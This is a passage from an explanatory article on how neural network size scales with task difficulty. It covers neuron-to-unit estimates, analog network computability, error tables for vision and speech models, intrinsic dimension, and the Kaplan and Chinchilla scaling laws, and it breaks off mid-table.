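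Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) reported that the version of the paper published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, estimated about 1,000 units for each neuron, which fits the preprint's seven layers of 128. Human neurons may need more. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applied the same method to human and rat neurons and found that, at every depth it tried, the networks were less accurate for the human ones.

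Beniaguev and colleagues stress that their figure is an upper bound, because their training may have missed a much smaller network. They also note that learning in a real neuron would correspond to changing only the first layer's weights. The other layers describe how that type of neuron works and would stay fixed. So even if each neuron were worth 1,000 units, the number of weights to learn might be close to the number of synapses.

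A more basic problem is that the number of units needed to imitate a neuron may differ from the number needed to do its useful work. The network had to predict the exact millisecond of each spike in response to random input. Synapses in the brain fail to pass on many of the spikes they receive, so the brain probably can't depend on all of that detail. Similarly, a computer needs many calculations to simulate the voltages inside a transistor, although the transistor may only be switching a signal on or off. Imitation can be inefficient in both directions. If it took 100 neurons to reproduce the exact output of one artificial unit and 1,000 units to reproduce the exact spikes of one neuron, we still wouldn't know which is more useful for recognising a face.

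There is some evidence that dendrites can compute more than a single threshold unit can. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues described electrical pulses in the dendrites of human cortical neurons that were strongest for moderate input and weakened as the input increased further. In their model, this let a single neuron respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. This function, the parity of two bits, takes at least two threshold units. But a neuron that can replace two units may still be worth far fewer than 1,000.

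### From a billion units to 100 trillion

For a human brain with about 86 billion neurons, the two extremes give very different network sizes. The last column shows the largest black-and-white picture that a memorising network of each size could handle.

| Assumption | Artificial units | Largest picture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons do the work of one unit | about 10⁹ | 29 pixels |
| One neuron does the work of one unit | about 10¹¹ | 36 pixels |
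| One neuron does the work of 1,000 units | about 10¹⁴ | 46 pixels |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 100,000. That could determine whether anyone can afford to build the network, but it adds only seventeen pixels to the largest picture.

A fixed ratio between neurons and units also doesn't affect the growth rate. If a family of tasks needs n² neurons, it needs n²/100 units at one extreme and 1,000n² at the other, and both are polynomial. If it needs 2ⁿ neurons, dividing by 100 offsets only about seven steps of difficulty. Sutskever's point about noise could therefore make his estimate of the necessary size much smaller, but we still couldn't work out from a single brain how that size grows with difficulty.

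The ratio might not be fixed, though. If harder tasks require more precise quantities, and the brain gets that precision by averaging, the number of neurons per unit quadruples with each additional bit. At ten spikes per neuron, an error of 0.1% would take 100,000 independent neurons. A brain could avoid this by representing each digit separately, as a computer does, with its own group of neurons. Von Neumann's method would then protect each digit with far fewer neurons.

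### Units with unlimited precision

The opposite possibility, that neurons can store and process numbers of unlimited precision, would be a more serious problem for the argument from the brain. A brain with few neurons could then carry out an enormous computation, and we could infer little from its size about how many ordinary artificial units the same task needs.

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann, 1992) describes a network of about 1,000 units that can run any computer program. A later version of the proof, by Siegelmann and Sontag, needs only 886. The units are connected in loops, so the network can work for as many steps as the program needs. Their outputs can be any fraction between 0 and 1.

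The network keeps its memory in the digits of these outputs. In a simplified decimal version, the digit 3 stands for a one and the digit 1 for a zero, so the list 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313. The network can read the first entry by checking whether the number is above 0.2. It can remove that entry by multiplying by ten and subtracting the first digit, or add a new entry by dividing by ten and adding 0.1 or 0.3. Two such lists can replace the tape of a Turing machine, one for the cells on each side of the head.

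With this kind of unit, the number of units doesn't have to grow with the difficulty of the task, because a harder task only needs more steps and more digits. Weights with infinitely many digits would make the network even more powerful, because they could store an infinite table of answers. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) notes that such a network could compute any function in exponential time, including functions that no computer program can compute. The number of units is then a poor measure of size, as it is for ReLU networks with enormous weights.

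Noise prevents a neuron in a brain from storing a long list of bits as a single number. A list of 1,000 bits needs a number with 1,000 correct digits, but an error of 3% already makes the second digit unreliable. Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that, under mild conditions, any amount of such noise reduces a network of fixed size to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Such a machine can't, for example, check whether the brackets in a formula match if they can be nested to any depth. The result also holds for networks of spiking neurons, even with unlimited time and infinitely precise weights.

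Maass and Orponen also considered networks without loops. They measured such a network by the largest number of examples for which some choice of weights can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. With noise, this number has a finite limit that doesn't depend on how many units come after the first hidden layer. The limits they proved are too large to be of much use for estimating the size of a practical network.

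A finite automaton can still be powerful. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons could reliably hold five bits, the brain could hold about 430 billion bits in its activity at any moment. But that capacity grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, so a small brain can't fit an exponentially large computation into the digits of its neurons' activity levels.

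## How has network size grown with difficulty in vision and speech?

Researchers test trained networks of many sizes on the same pictures and recordings, which gives several points on a curve of performance against size, while a single brain gives only one.

### From handwritten digits to photographs

In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues described LeNet-5, a convolutional network with about 60,000 parameters that misread 0.95% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set. The standard harder test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that networks sort into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winner of the 2010 ImageNet competition, which used support vector machines, missed the right category with all five of its best guesses for 28.2% of the photographs, and that AlexNet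 reduced this to 16.4% in 2012. AlexNet was a convolutional network that Sutskever built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton.

The table below uses a stricter measure, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong. The figures for AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 come from *MAPS* (2026), those for EfficientNet-B7 from *StableTTA* (2026), and those for Noisy Student from Thompson and colleagues. ViT-G/14 is a vision transformer, which applies the design behind most language models to patches of an image. Xiaohua Zhai and colleagues at Google described it in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021). The two current networks come from *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026) and *ViT-5* (2026). The size of ViT-5-L is estimated from other "large" vision transformers, which *Beyond Resolution* (2026) lists at 303 to 316 million parameters.

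| Network | Year | Task | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 1998 (history) | Digits | 60,000 | 0.95% |
| AlexNet | 2012 (history) | ImageNet | 61.1 million | 43.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 (history) | ImageNet | 6.6 million | 30.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 2015 (history) | ImageNet | 11.7 million | 30.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 (history) | ImageNet | 5.3 million | 22.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 2019 (history) | ImageNet | 66.3 million | 15.9% |
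| Noisy Student | 2019 (history) | ImageNet | 480 million | 11.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | 2021 (history) | ImageNet | 1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| LiAuto-MindViT-S | 2026 | ImageNet | 36.8 million | 16.1% |
| ViT-5-L | 2026 | ImageNet | about 300 million | 14.0% |

ViT-G/14 has the lowest error even though it is older than ViT-5-L, partly because it was trained on about 3 billion photographs, while ViT-5-L was trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million.

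An MNIST digit has 784 input values. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528, because each of its 224 by 224 pixels has a value for red, green and blue. With 256 levels per value, the number of possible inputs rises from about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ to about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁸. The number of parameters rose 88-fold from LeNet-5 to EfficientNet-B0, less than the 192-fold rise in the number of input values. Even ViT-G/14 has only about 30,000 times as many parameters as LeNet-5. Network size therefore has not grown in proportion to the number of possible inputs. But the two tasks differ in more than input size, and ViT-G/14's error rate on photographs is still ten times LeNet-5's error rate on digits.

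The table also shows that a later, smaller network can beat a larger one. GoogLeNet made far fewer errors than AlexNet with about a ninth of the parameters, and EfficientNet-B0 halved AlexNet's error with even fewer. More than 90% of AlexNet's parameters are in three fully connected layers, which later designs shrank or removed. *StableTTA* also lists EfficientNetV2-S, a later network that slightly outperforms EfficientNet-B7 with 21.5 million parameters instead of 66.3 million. LiAuto-MindViT-S, with 36.8 million, does slightly better than the older ConvNeXt-Small, which has 50.2 million.

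Among the largest current networks, too, a smaller network can score higher than a larger one. *DINOv3* (2025) compares general-purpose vision networks on twelve smaller classification tests. DINOv3, with 7 billion parameters, averages 93.0% correct. AM-RADIOv2.5, which is in the same size class as the earlier 1.1-billion-parameter DINOv2, averages 93.9%.

Better training can also reduce a network's errors without making it larger. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) tested networks on ImageNet with their weights frozen, except for a newly trained final layer. CLIP-B/16, from 2021, misclassified 20.7% of the photographs. DINOv3-B/16, a network of similar size from 2025 that was trained to imitate a 7-billion-parameter network, misclassified 16.4%. The size of a record-holding network is therefore only an upper limit on the size required for the task, and researchers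 have often lowered that limit.

### Speech recognition

Thirty seconds of sound, at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, takes 7.68 million bits, so there are 2^7,680,000 possible recordings. *Earlybird* (Mahendrakar, 2026) describes a speech recogniser with 29 million parameters that fits into 16.8 megabytes. A table of the same size that stored a yes-or-no answer for every possible input could cover inputs of only 27 bits, which is less than two samples of sound.

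Speech recognisers are usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of words they get wrong, leave out or add, as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) averages this rate over eight sets of English recordings, including audiobooks, meetings and company earnings calls. Most of the scores below come from that leaderboard as of March 2026. Those for Earlybird and the two small Whisper models come from Mahendrakar, who tested Whisper small.en on only about 200 recordings from most of the sets. *BuzzASR* (2026) gives the size of Cohere Transcribe, and *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) gives the size of Whisper Large v3.

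| Recogniser | Year | Parameters | Languages | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny.en | 2022 (history) | 39 million | 1 | 12.2% |
| Whisper small.en | 2022 (history) | 244 million | 1 | 8.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2023 (history) | 1.5 billion | 99 | 7.4% |
| Voxtral Small | 2025 | 24 billion | 8 | 6.6% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 1 | 6.1% |
| Granite Speech 3.3 | 2025 | 8 billion | 5 | 5.8% |
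| Granite Speech 4.0 | by March 2026 | 1 billion | 6 | 5.5% |
| Cohere Transcribe | 2026 | 2 billion | 14 | 5.4% |
| Earlybird | 2026 | 29 million | 1 | 11.7% |

An older system, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 from 2015, had about 100 million parameters and an error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech clean, a set of clearly read audiobooks. Earlybird has less than a third as many parameters and an error rate of 3.4% on a sample of the same set. The lowest error rates on that set in *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) are 1.17% for StepAudio 3 ASR Max and 1.19% for Hy ASR 3.0.

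The fairest comparisons between large and small speech recognisers are between models from the same company. IBM's Granite Speech 4.0 has an eighth as many parameters as the largest version of Granite Speech 3.3, but it handles one more language and makes slightly fewer errors. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) reports error rates of 6.3% for NVIDIA's Parakeet v3, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 7.2% for its Canary v2, which has 1 billion. Both models cover 25 languages. Parakeet v2 beats Voxtral Small, which is 40 times its size, but Voxtral handles seven more languages.

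Adding parameters to large speech recognisers may improve them only slightly. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* found that a model with 30 billion parameters in total reduced an error measure by only 3.6% relative to Whisper Large v3. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports a gap that is "not huge" between its models of 2 billion and 30 billion parameters. Its explanation is that the audio encoder, which processes the sound, already picks up most of the information a transcript needs.

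Whisper's English-only models show how accuracy changes with size within one design. On Mahendrakar's samples, going from 39 to 74 million parameters, slightly less than double, reduced the error rate by about a fifth, from 12.0% to 9.7%. Reducing it by slightly less than another fifth, to 8.0%, took 244 million parameters, more than three times as many. Three models are too few to show whether the required size grows faster than any fixed power of accuracy, or grows polynomially while some errors, such as mistakes in the reference transcripts, remain at any size.

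We can also make speech recognition harder by adding languages. Parakeet v3 has the same number of parameters as Parakeet v2 but handles 25 languages instead of one, and its English error rate is only 0.27 percentage points higher. If each added language doubled the size a recogniser needed, the 24 extra languages would have required a network nearly 17 million times as large.

Background noise increases errors more in the small model, Earlybird, than in Whisper base.en, which has 74 million parameters. On a small sample of clean audiobook speech, both had an error rate of 2.3%. When Mahendrakar added background chatter ten decibels quieter than the speech, Earlybird's error rate on a larger sample was 32.0% and Whisper's was 8.9%. The difference in noise may not be entirely due to size, because Whisper was also trained on far more speech.

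### A direct test of polynomial against exponential growth

Thompson and colleagues used 1,058 research papers to look for a rate of growth. The papers covered image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The researchers also wanted to include speech recognition, but too few papers gave enough detail.

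They measured computing power instead of network size, and defined performance as one divided by the error rate. If computing power grows as a fixed power of performance, a graph of the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the computing power is a straight line. For 51 ImageNet networks, they fitted a line with a slope of −0.11, so computing power grew as about the ninth power of performance. Halving the error therefore took 2⁹, or about 500, times the computing power. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, so the true factor could be from 128 to about 15,000.

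Thompson and colleagues compared this with a theoretical minimum of the fourth power, which they derived with a rough calculation:

1. The error of a statistical estimate falls at best as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Doubling performance therefore takes at least four times the examples.
2. Deep networks usually have more parameters than examples, so the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to n.
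3. The cost of training is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it grows as n², the fourth power of performance.

By this calculation, halving the error takes at least 16 times the computing power. The fourth power isn't quite comparable with the ninth, because it describes the computation needed for training, while the ninth describes the calculations a network does each time it processes an image. Those calculations should grow roughly with the number of parameters, which in the same theory grows only as the square of performance. The gap between theory and practice is therefore wider than the two exponents suggest. The second step of the calculation also doesn't always hold, since ViT-G/14 was trained on more images than it has parameters.

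When Thompson and colleagues added the year of each network to the analysis to account for better methods, the exponent stayed the same. Three years of progress had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power. When they considered only the best results for each amount of computing power, the exponent rose to 11.

The comparison between polynomial and exponential growth was less clear. For the 51 ImageNet networks, the polynomial explained 43% of the variance in the logarithm of the error, while an exponential explained 36% of the variance in the error itself, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The exponential fit also can't hold indefinitely, because the error falls by about six percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power and would reach zero at roughly 150,000 times AlexNet's computing power.

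Thompson and colleagues repeated the test with the total computing power of the hardware that trained each network, which is the number of processors times their speed times the training time. Here the exponential relates computing power to one divided by the error:

| Task | Networks | Power of performance | Variance explained by polynomial | Variance explained by exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
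| Image classification | 13 | about 14 | 45% | 48% |
| Object detection | 33 | about 50 | 29% | 27% |
| Question answering | 16 | 7.7 | 68% | 76% |
| Named-entity recognition | 13 | about 50 | 42% | 41% |
| English–French translation | 13 | about 50 | 52% | 49% |

The polynomial fits better for three tasks, but by at most three percentage points, and the exponential fits better for the other two. Thompson and colleagues concluded that polynomials explain the data best overall and that exponential growth is also plausible. There are too few networks, and the differences are too small, to give strong support to either.

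Polynomial and exponential growth give very different forecasts. The best ImageNet error in the study's projections was 11.5%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 10⁵ times the computing power under polynomial growth and 10¹³ times under exponential growth. For an error of 1%, the factors are 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁰⁶. Even polynomial growth can be steep. With an exponent of 50, halving the error takes about 10¹⁵ times the computing power.

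Later work supports a power law over part of the range. Zhai and colleagues trained vision transformers with up to about 2 billion parameters and found that the error fell roughly as a power of the training computation, then began to level off above zero for the largest networks. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022) that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ImageNet accuracy about every nine months. That is a 16-fold reduction in three years, somewhat more than Thompson and colleagues found.

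### Why computing power is not network size

Networks with similar numbers of parameters can need very different amounts of computation. EfficientNet-B7 has 9% more parameters than AlexNet, but by the figures in *StableTTA* it does 53 times as many calculations per image. A convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions, so a larger image or a finer grid of positions means more calculations with the same weights.

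The total computation used in training also depends on how many images the network processes and how often. Noisy Student has only eight times as many parameters as AlexNet, but training it took more than 500 times as many chip-days. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five or six days, while Noisy Student trained for six days on about 1,000 specialised chips, which were also faster.

The EfficientNet models share one design. From B0 to B7, the error falls from 22.3% to 15.9%, while the number of parameters rises 12.5-fold and the number of calculations per image rises 97-fold. If both follow a power law, parameters grow as about the seventh power of the reciprocal of the error, and calculations as about the thirteenth. Halving the error would then take about 170 times the parameters and more than 10,000 times the calculations. These exponents are rough, because the errors of B0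 and B7 differ by a factor of only 1.4.

So the exponent of nine probably overstates how fast the networks themselves had to grow. It also isn't purely a measure of computing power, because Thompson and colleagues estimated the number of calculations from the network's size when a paper reported only the size.

### The intrinsic dimension of images

An exponent of seven or nine is high for a polynomial, but very low for a function that could vary freely with 150,528 inputs. One explanation is that photographs have a low intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent quantities needed to locate a point in a set of data. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) illustrates this with points that spread through three dimensions but have an intrinsic dimension of two. A rolled-up sheet of paper also has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers can identify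 any spot on it.

Researchers can estimate this dimension from the distances between data points. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours inside it by two on a line, four on a surface and 2ᵈ in d dimensions. When d is high, most neighbours are therefore at nearly the same distance. If the points are evenly spread over short distances, a fraction μ⁻ᵈ of them have a second-nearest neighbour more than μ times as far away as the nearest. For μ = 1.1, meaning more than 10% farther away, that fraction is 83% in two dimensions, 39% in ten and 2% in forty.

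Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a related method with between 3 and 20 neighbours. They estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories), and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. An ImageNet image has 192 times as many input values as an MNIST image, but the estimated dimension of ImageNet is only about three or four times that of MNIST.

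To check the method, they used a network that generates pictures from 128 numbers. They fixed all but ten of the numbers and generated pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, so the set of pictures had an intrinsic dimension of at most ten. The estimates were around ten, even though each picture consisted of 49,152 values.

Pope and colleagues then trained a standard network, ResNet-18, to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. When they raised the number of free inputs from 16 to 128, the network needed more training pictures to reach the same accuracy. When they instead repeated pixels to enlarge the pictures from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256, the number it needed hardly changed. The trend was similar for real photographs, but with exceptions, so the dimension isn't the only thing that matters.

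The estimates of ImageNet's dimension may be too low. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) tested such estimation methods on artificial data of known dimension. The methods were fairly accurate up to about twenty dimensions and usually underestimated higher ones. Nobody can check this directly for real photographs, because their true dimension is unknown.

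### How dimension sets the price of accuracy

Sharma and Kaplan proposed that the intrinsic dimension, d, determines how quickly a network improves with size. In their account, a network first maps its inputs to a d-dimensional space that contains only what matters for the task. It then uses additional parameters to divide this space into smaller cells.

Suppose each cell has a width of s. Filling the space takes about s⁻ᵈ cells, so N parameters give a width of about N^(−1/d). A network of ReLUs follows the target function with a flat piece in each cell. Because the target curves away from the flat piece, the error is proportional to s², and the squared error to s⁴. The loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, therefore follows

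L ∝ N^(−4/d)

This formula is a scaling law, which relates a network's error to its size. It holds for the average squared error and, with a suitable adjustment, for the usual loss in classification. By the formula, halving the loss takes 2^(d/4) times the parameters:

| Intrinsic dimension | Increase in parameters to halve the loss | Increase in parameters to reduce the loss tenfold |
|---|---|---|
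| 8 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 20 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 26 | 91 times | 3.2 million times |
| 43 | 1,700 times | 56 billion times |

As with a grid of stored values, the required size grows polynomially with accuracy when d is fixed, in proportion to (1/L)^(d/4), but exponentially with d. Reducing L tenfold requires a network 10^(d/4) times as large, so every four additional dimensions multiply that factor by ten. This is a milder form of the curse of dimensionality, in which d replaces the number of pixels.

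Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on tasks whose dimension they could control. A "teacher" network with random weights computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs, and "student" networks of different sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. The value of d inferred from the students' rate of improvement closely matched the dimension measured inside the students. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 also fitted the formula well. Results on MNIST and two similar datasets were less clear, because the networks began to overfit. For a language model, the measured dimension was above 90, but the value inferred from the rate of improvement was only about 53.

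For the EfficientNet family, the formula converts an exponent of about seven to a dimension of about 30, which is within the range that Pope and colleagues found for ImageNet. This match is weak support for the formula, because the formula assumes unlimited training data, and Sharma and Kaplan point out that the EfficientNets don't meet that condition. Sharma and Kaplan also measured the dimension in a network's last hidden layer, where it can be much lower than in the pixels. For CIFAR-10, they cite about 8 in stronger networks, while Pope and colleagues found 13 to 26 in the pixels.

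The formula gives only a lower limit on how quickly networks improve with size, and a task with a simple structure can require a much smaller network. Sharma and Kaplan added up the outputs of three teachers, each with three separate inputs. The combined task had a measured dimension of about nine, but the students improved as quickly as if it had been three, presumably because they learned each part separately. When they combined a teacher of three inputs with one of six, the larger part determined the rate of improvement. This agrees with the theory of compositional sparsity, in which the exponent depends on the largest number of inputs to any one constituent. If recognising photographs breaks down into parts in this way, the required size need not grow exponentially even with the intrinsic dimension.

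## How has network size grown with difficulty in language?

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Researchers have trained networks on this one task at sizes from under a thousand parameters to more than ten billion, so performance can be plotted against size at many points.

A lookup table for the task would quickly become too large as the number of tokens it took into account grew. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a table with a row for every pair of tokens would have about 2.5 billion rows, each with its own list of probabilities. The paper's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and could take 1,024 tokens into account. A table covering every sequence of that length would need about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ rows.

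### The sizes of language models

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had 1.8 trillion according to Erdil (2024) in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, though OpenAI has not confirmed this widely reported number.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Published |
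| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | Published |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Published |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | Published |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 530 billion | Published |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | Published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Unconfirmed reports |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Erdil's estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Erdil's estimate |
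| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | Published |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 1.04 trillion | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Published |

Erdil, then at the research institute Epoch AI, concluded in December 2024 that the best models had shrunk by nearly a factor of ten since GPT-4. He inferred the sizes of closed models from their speed and price, because a smaller model produces text faster and more cheaply on the same chips. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, while GPT-4 Turbo, released between the two, produced at most about 55. Erdil used chip costs to estimate that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, and warned that this could be wrong by a factor of two.

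Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide firmer evidence. By late 2024, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) had scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks.

Erdil's main explanation is that demand for AI products rose sharply after GPT-4. A company trains a model once but has to run it for every user, so it can save money by training a smaller model on more text. Companies also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Smaller models are also better suited to writing out long reasoning before they answer, because each token costs less.

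He did not expect models to keep shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Outsiders can't check this for the leading closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their sizes. But the largest open-weight models have grown, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is now close to the size reported for GPT-4.

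The last three models in the table use a design called a mixture of experts. Many of their layers consist of separate sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of these run for each token. A model's total number of parameters determines how much memory it takes up, while the number it uses for any one token, called its active parameters, determines how much calculation each token requires. Kimi K2.5 has six times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but less than a fifth as many active ones, about 32 billion.

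We can't tell from this record how fast size has to grow with difficulty, because training methods, data and abilities all changed along with size. To find out, we need experiments that vary size and keep the task the same.

### Kaplan's scaling law

Researchers measure a language model's performance by its loss. For each token in a test text, they take the probability that the model gave to the correct token and calculate the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it 20% has a loss of 1.6.

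Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When there was plenty of training text, the loss followed this formula:

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.
- N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³.

The formula gives a loss of 3.9 for a model with 1.5 million parameters and 2.3 for one with 1.5 billion. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.076)).

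This growth is polynomial, because N is proportional to the thirteenth power of 1/L, but it quickly becomes unaffordable. Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, halving the loss would take about 14 trillion, and halving it again would take about 10¹⁷. Erdil estimated that companies could run a 100-trillion-parameter model on 2024 hardware for about $3,000 per million tokens, 300 times the price of GPT-4o. The second halving would need a model more than a thousand times larger.

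The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. In a standard transformer, the number of parameters is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. GPT-2 has 48 layers of width 1,600, which gives 1.47 billion. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 has 1.3 billion, and its loss was within 3% of GPT-2's. Only networks with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions departed from the trend. This result is consistent with the theorems in which extra layers save exponentially many units, because those theorems concern particular functions. The loss is averaged over ordinary text, where few tokens may depend on a long series of steps.

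### Chinchilla and the unpredictable part of text

Kaplan's formula can't hold at all sizes, because it lets the loss fall towards zero. Nobody can predict every word of a new text, so some loss must remain however large the model is. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a constant for this unpredictable part and a term for the amount of training text:

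L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They fitted it to more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found mistakes in the fit. Without access to the original data, they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had also made the published formula less accurate. The published margins of error were so narrow that achieving them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

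| Symbol | Meaning | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Loss that remains at any size | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | Scale of the loss due to limited size | 406 | 482 |
| α | Exponent for the number of parameters, N | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | Scale of the loss due to limited text | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | Exponent for the number of training tokens, D | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The correction hardly changed the exponent for size. With an exponent of 0.34, halving the part of the loss that depends on size takes about 7.7 times the parameters. With the corrected value it takes about 7.3 times, though the uncertainty in the exponent allows anything from 6 to 9.5. The number of parameters is therefore proportional to roughly the inverse cube of that part of the loss, which is far less steep than the inverse thirteenth power.

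But Kaplan's exponent applies to the entire loss, so the figure of 9,000 is for halving all of it. The Chinchilla exponent applies only to the part of the loss that adding parameters can remove. At least 1.8 always remains in the Chinchilla formula, so no number of parameters can reduce the loss from 2 to 1.

The two formulas also agree over part of the range that both studies covered. With unlimited text, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.61 at 100 million parameters and 2.13 at 1.5 billion. A curve without a constant that passes through these two points has an exponent of 0.076, the same as Kaplan's. The formulas diverge for larger models, and at 1.8 trillion parameters Kaplan's gives a loss of 1.34 while the corrected Chinchilla formula gives 1.84. The match suggests that Kaplan's exponent is small partly because the formula has no constant, but the evidence is inexact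 because the studies used different text and counted parameters slightly differently. The choice of formula also affects estimates of the intrinsic dimension of text, since an exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions and one of 0.34 implies about 12.

Hoffmann and colleagues also changed how developers divide computing power between size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D calculations. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make the model larger, partly because larger models learn more from each token, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. With ten times the computing power, they would train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, which keeps the ratio at roughly 20 tokens per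 parameter. Much of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they could have been.

To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, DeepMind. The corrected formula shows why the smaller model should do better:

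| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited text | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks, as well as Megatron-Turing NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters as Chinchilla. Many of the largest models of that period were therefore much larger than they needed to be to perform as well as they did.

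*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Chinchilla formula predicts a model's loss less accurately the further that model's computing power is from that of the models used to fit the formula.

Scaling laws describe parameters, while most of the theory about network size counts units. To connect the two, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, trained small networks on simple tasks such as squaring a number, while penalising them for using many units. The error was roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of units in use. When one network had to do two tasks, the share of units each task used stayed about the same as the total grew. Song and colleagues then assumed that the number of parameters in a language model grows as the cube of the number of units, which their experiments didn't test. Under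 that assumption, error falls with the number of parameters with an exponent of 1/3, close to Chinchilla's 0.34. The cube makes sense if depth grows in proportion to width and the units are those of one layer. At a fixed depth, parameters grow only as the square of the number of units, and the exponent would be 1/2.

### Is a power law an exponential cost?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and the computational scientists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi have objected that scaling laws like these mean the resources required grow exponentially. Kaplan's law for computing power has an exponent of only 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. The usual reply is that a power law is polynomial by definition. Which is right depends on how we measure progress.

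The corrected Chinchilla formula gives these sizes for a model that starts with 1.5 billion parameters and has unlimited text:

| Halvings | Loss due to limited size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
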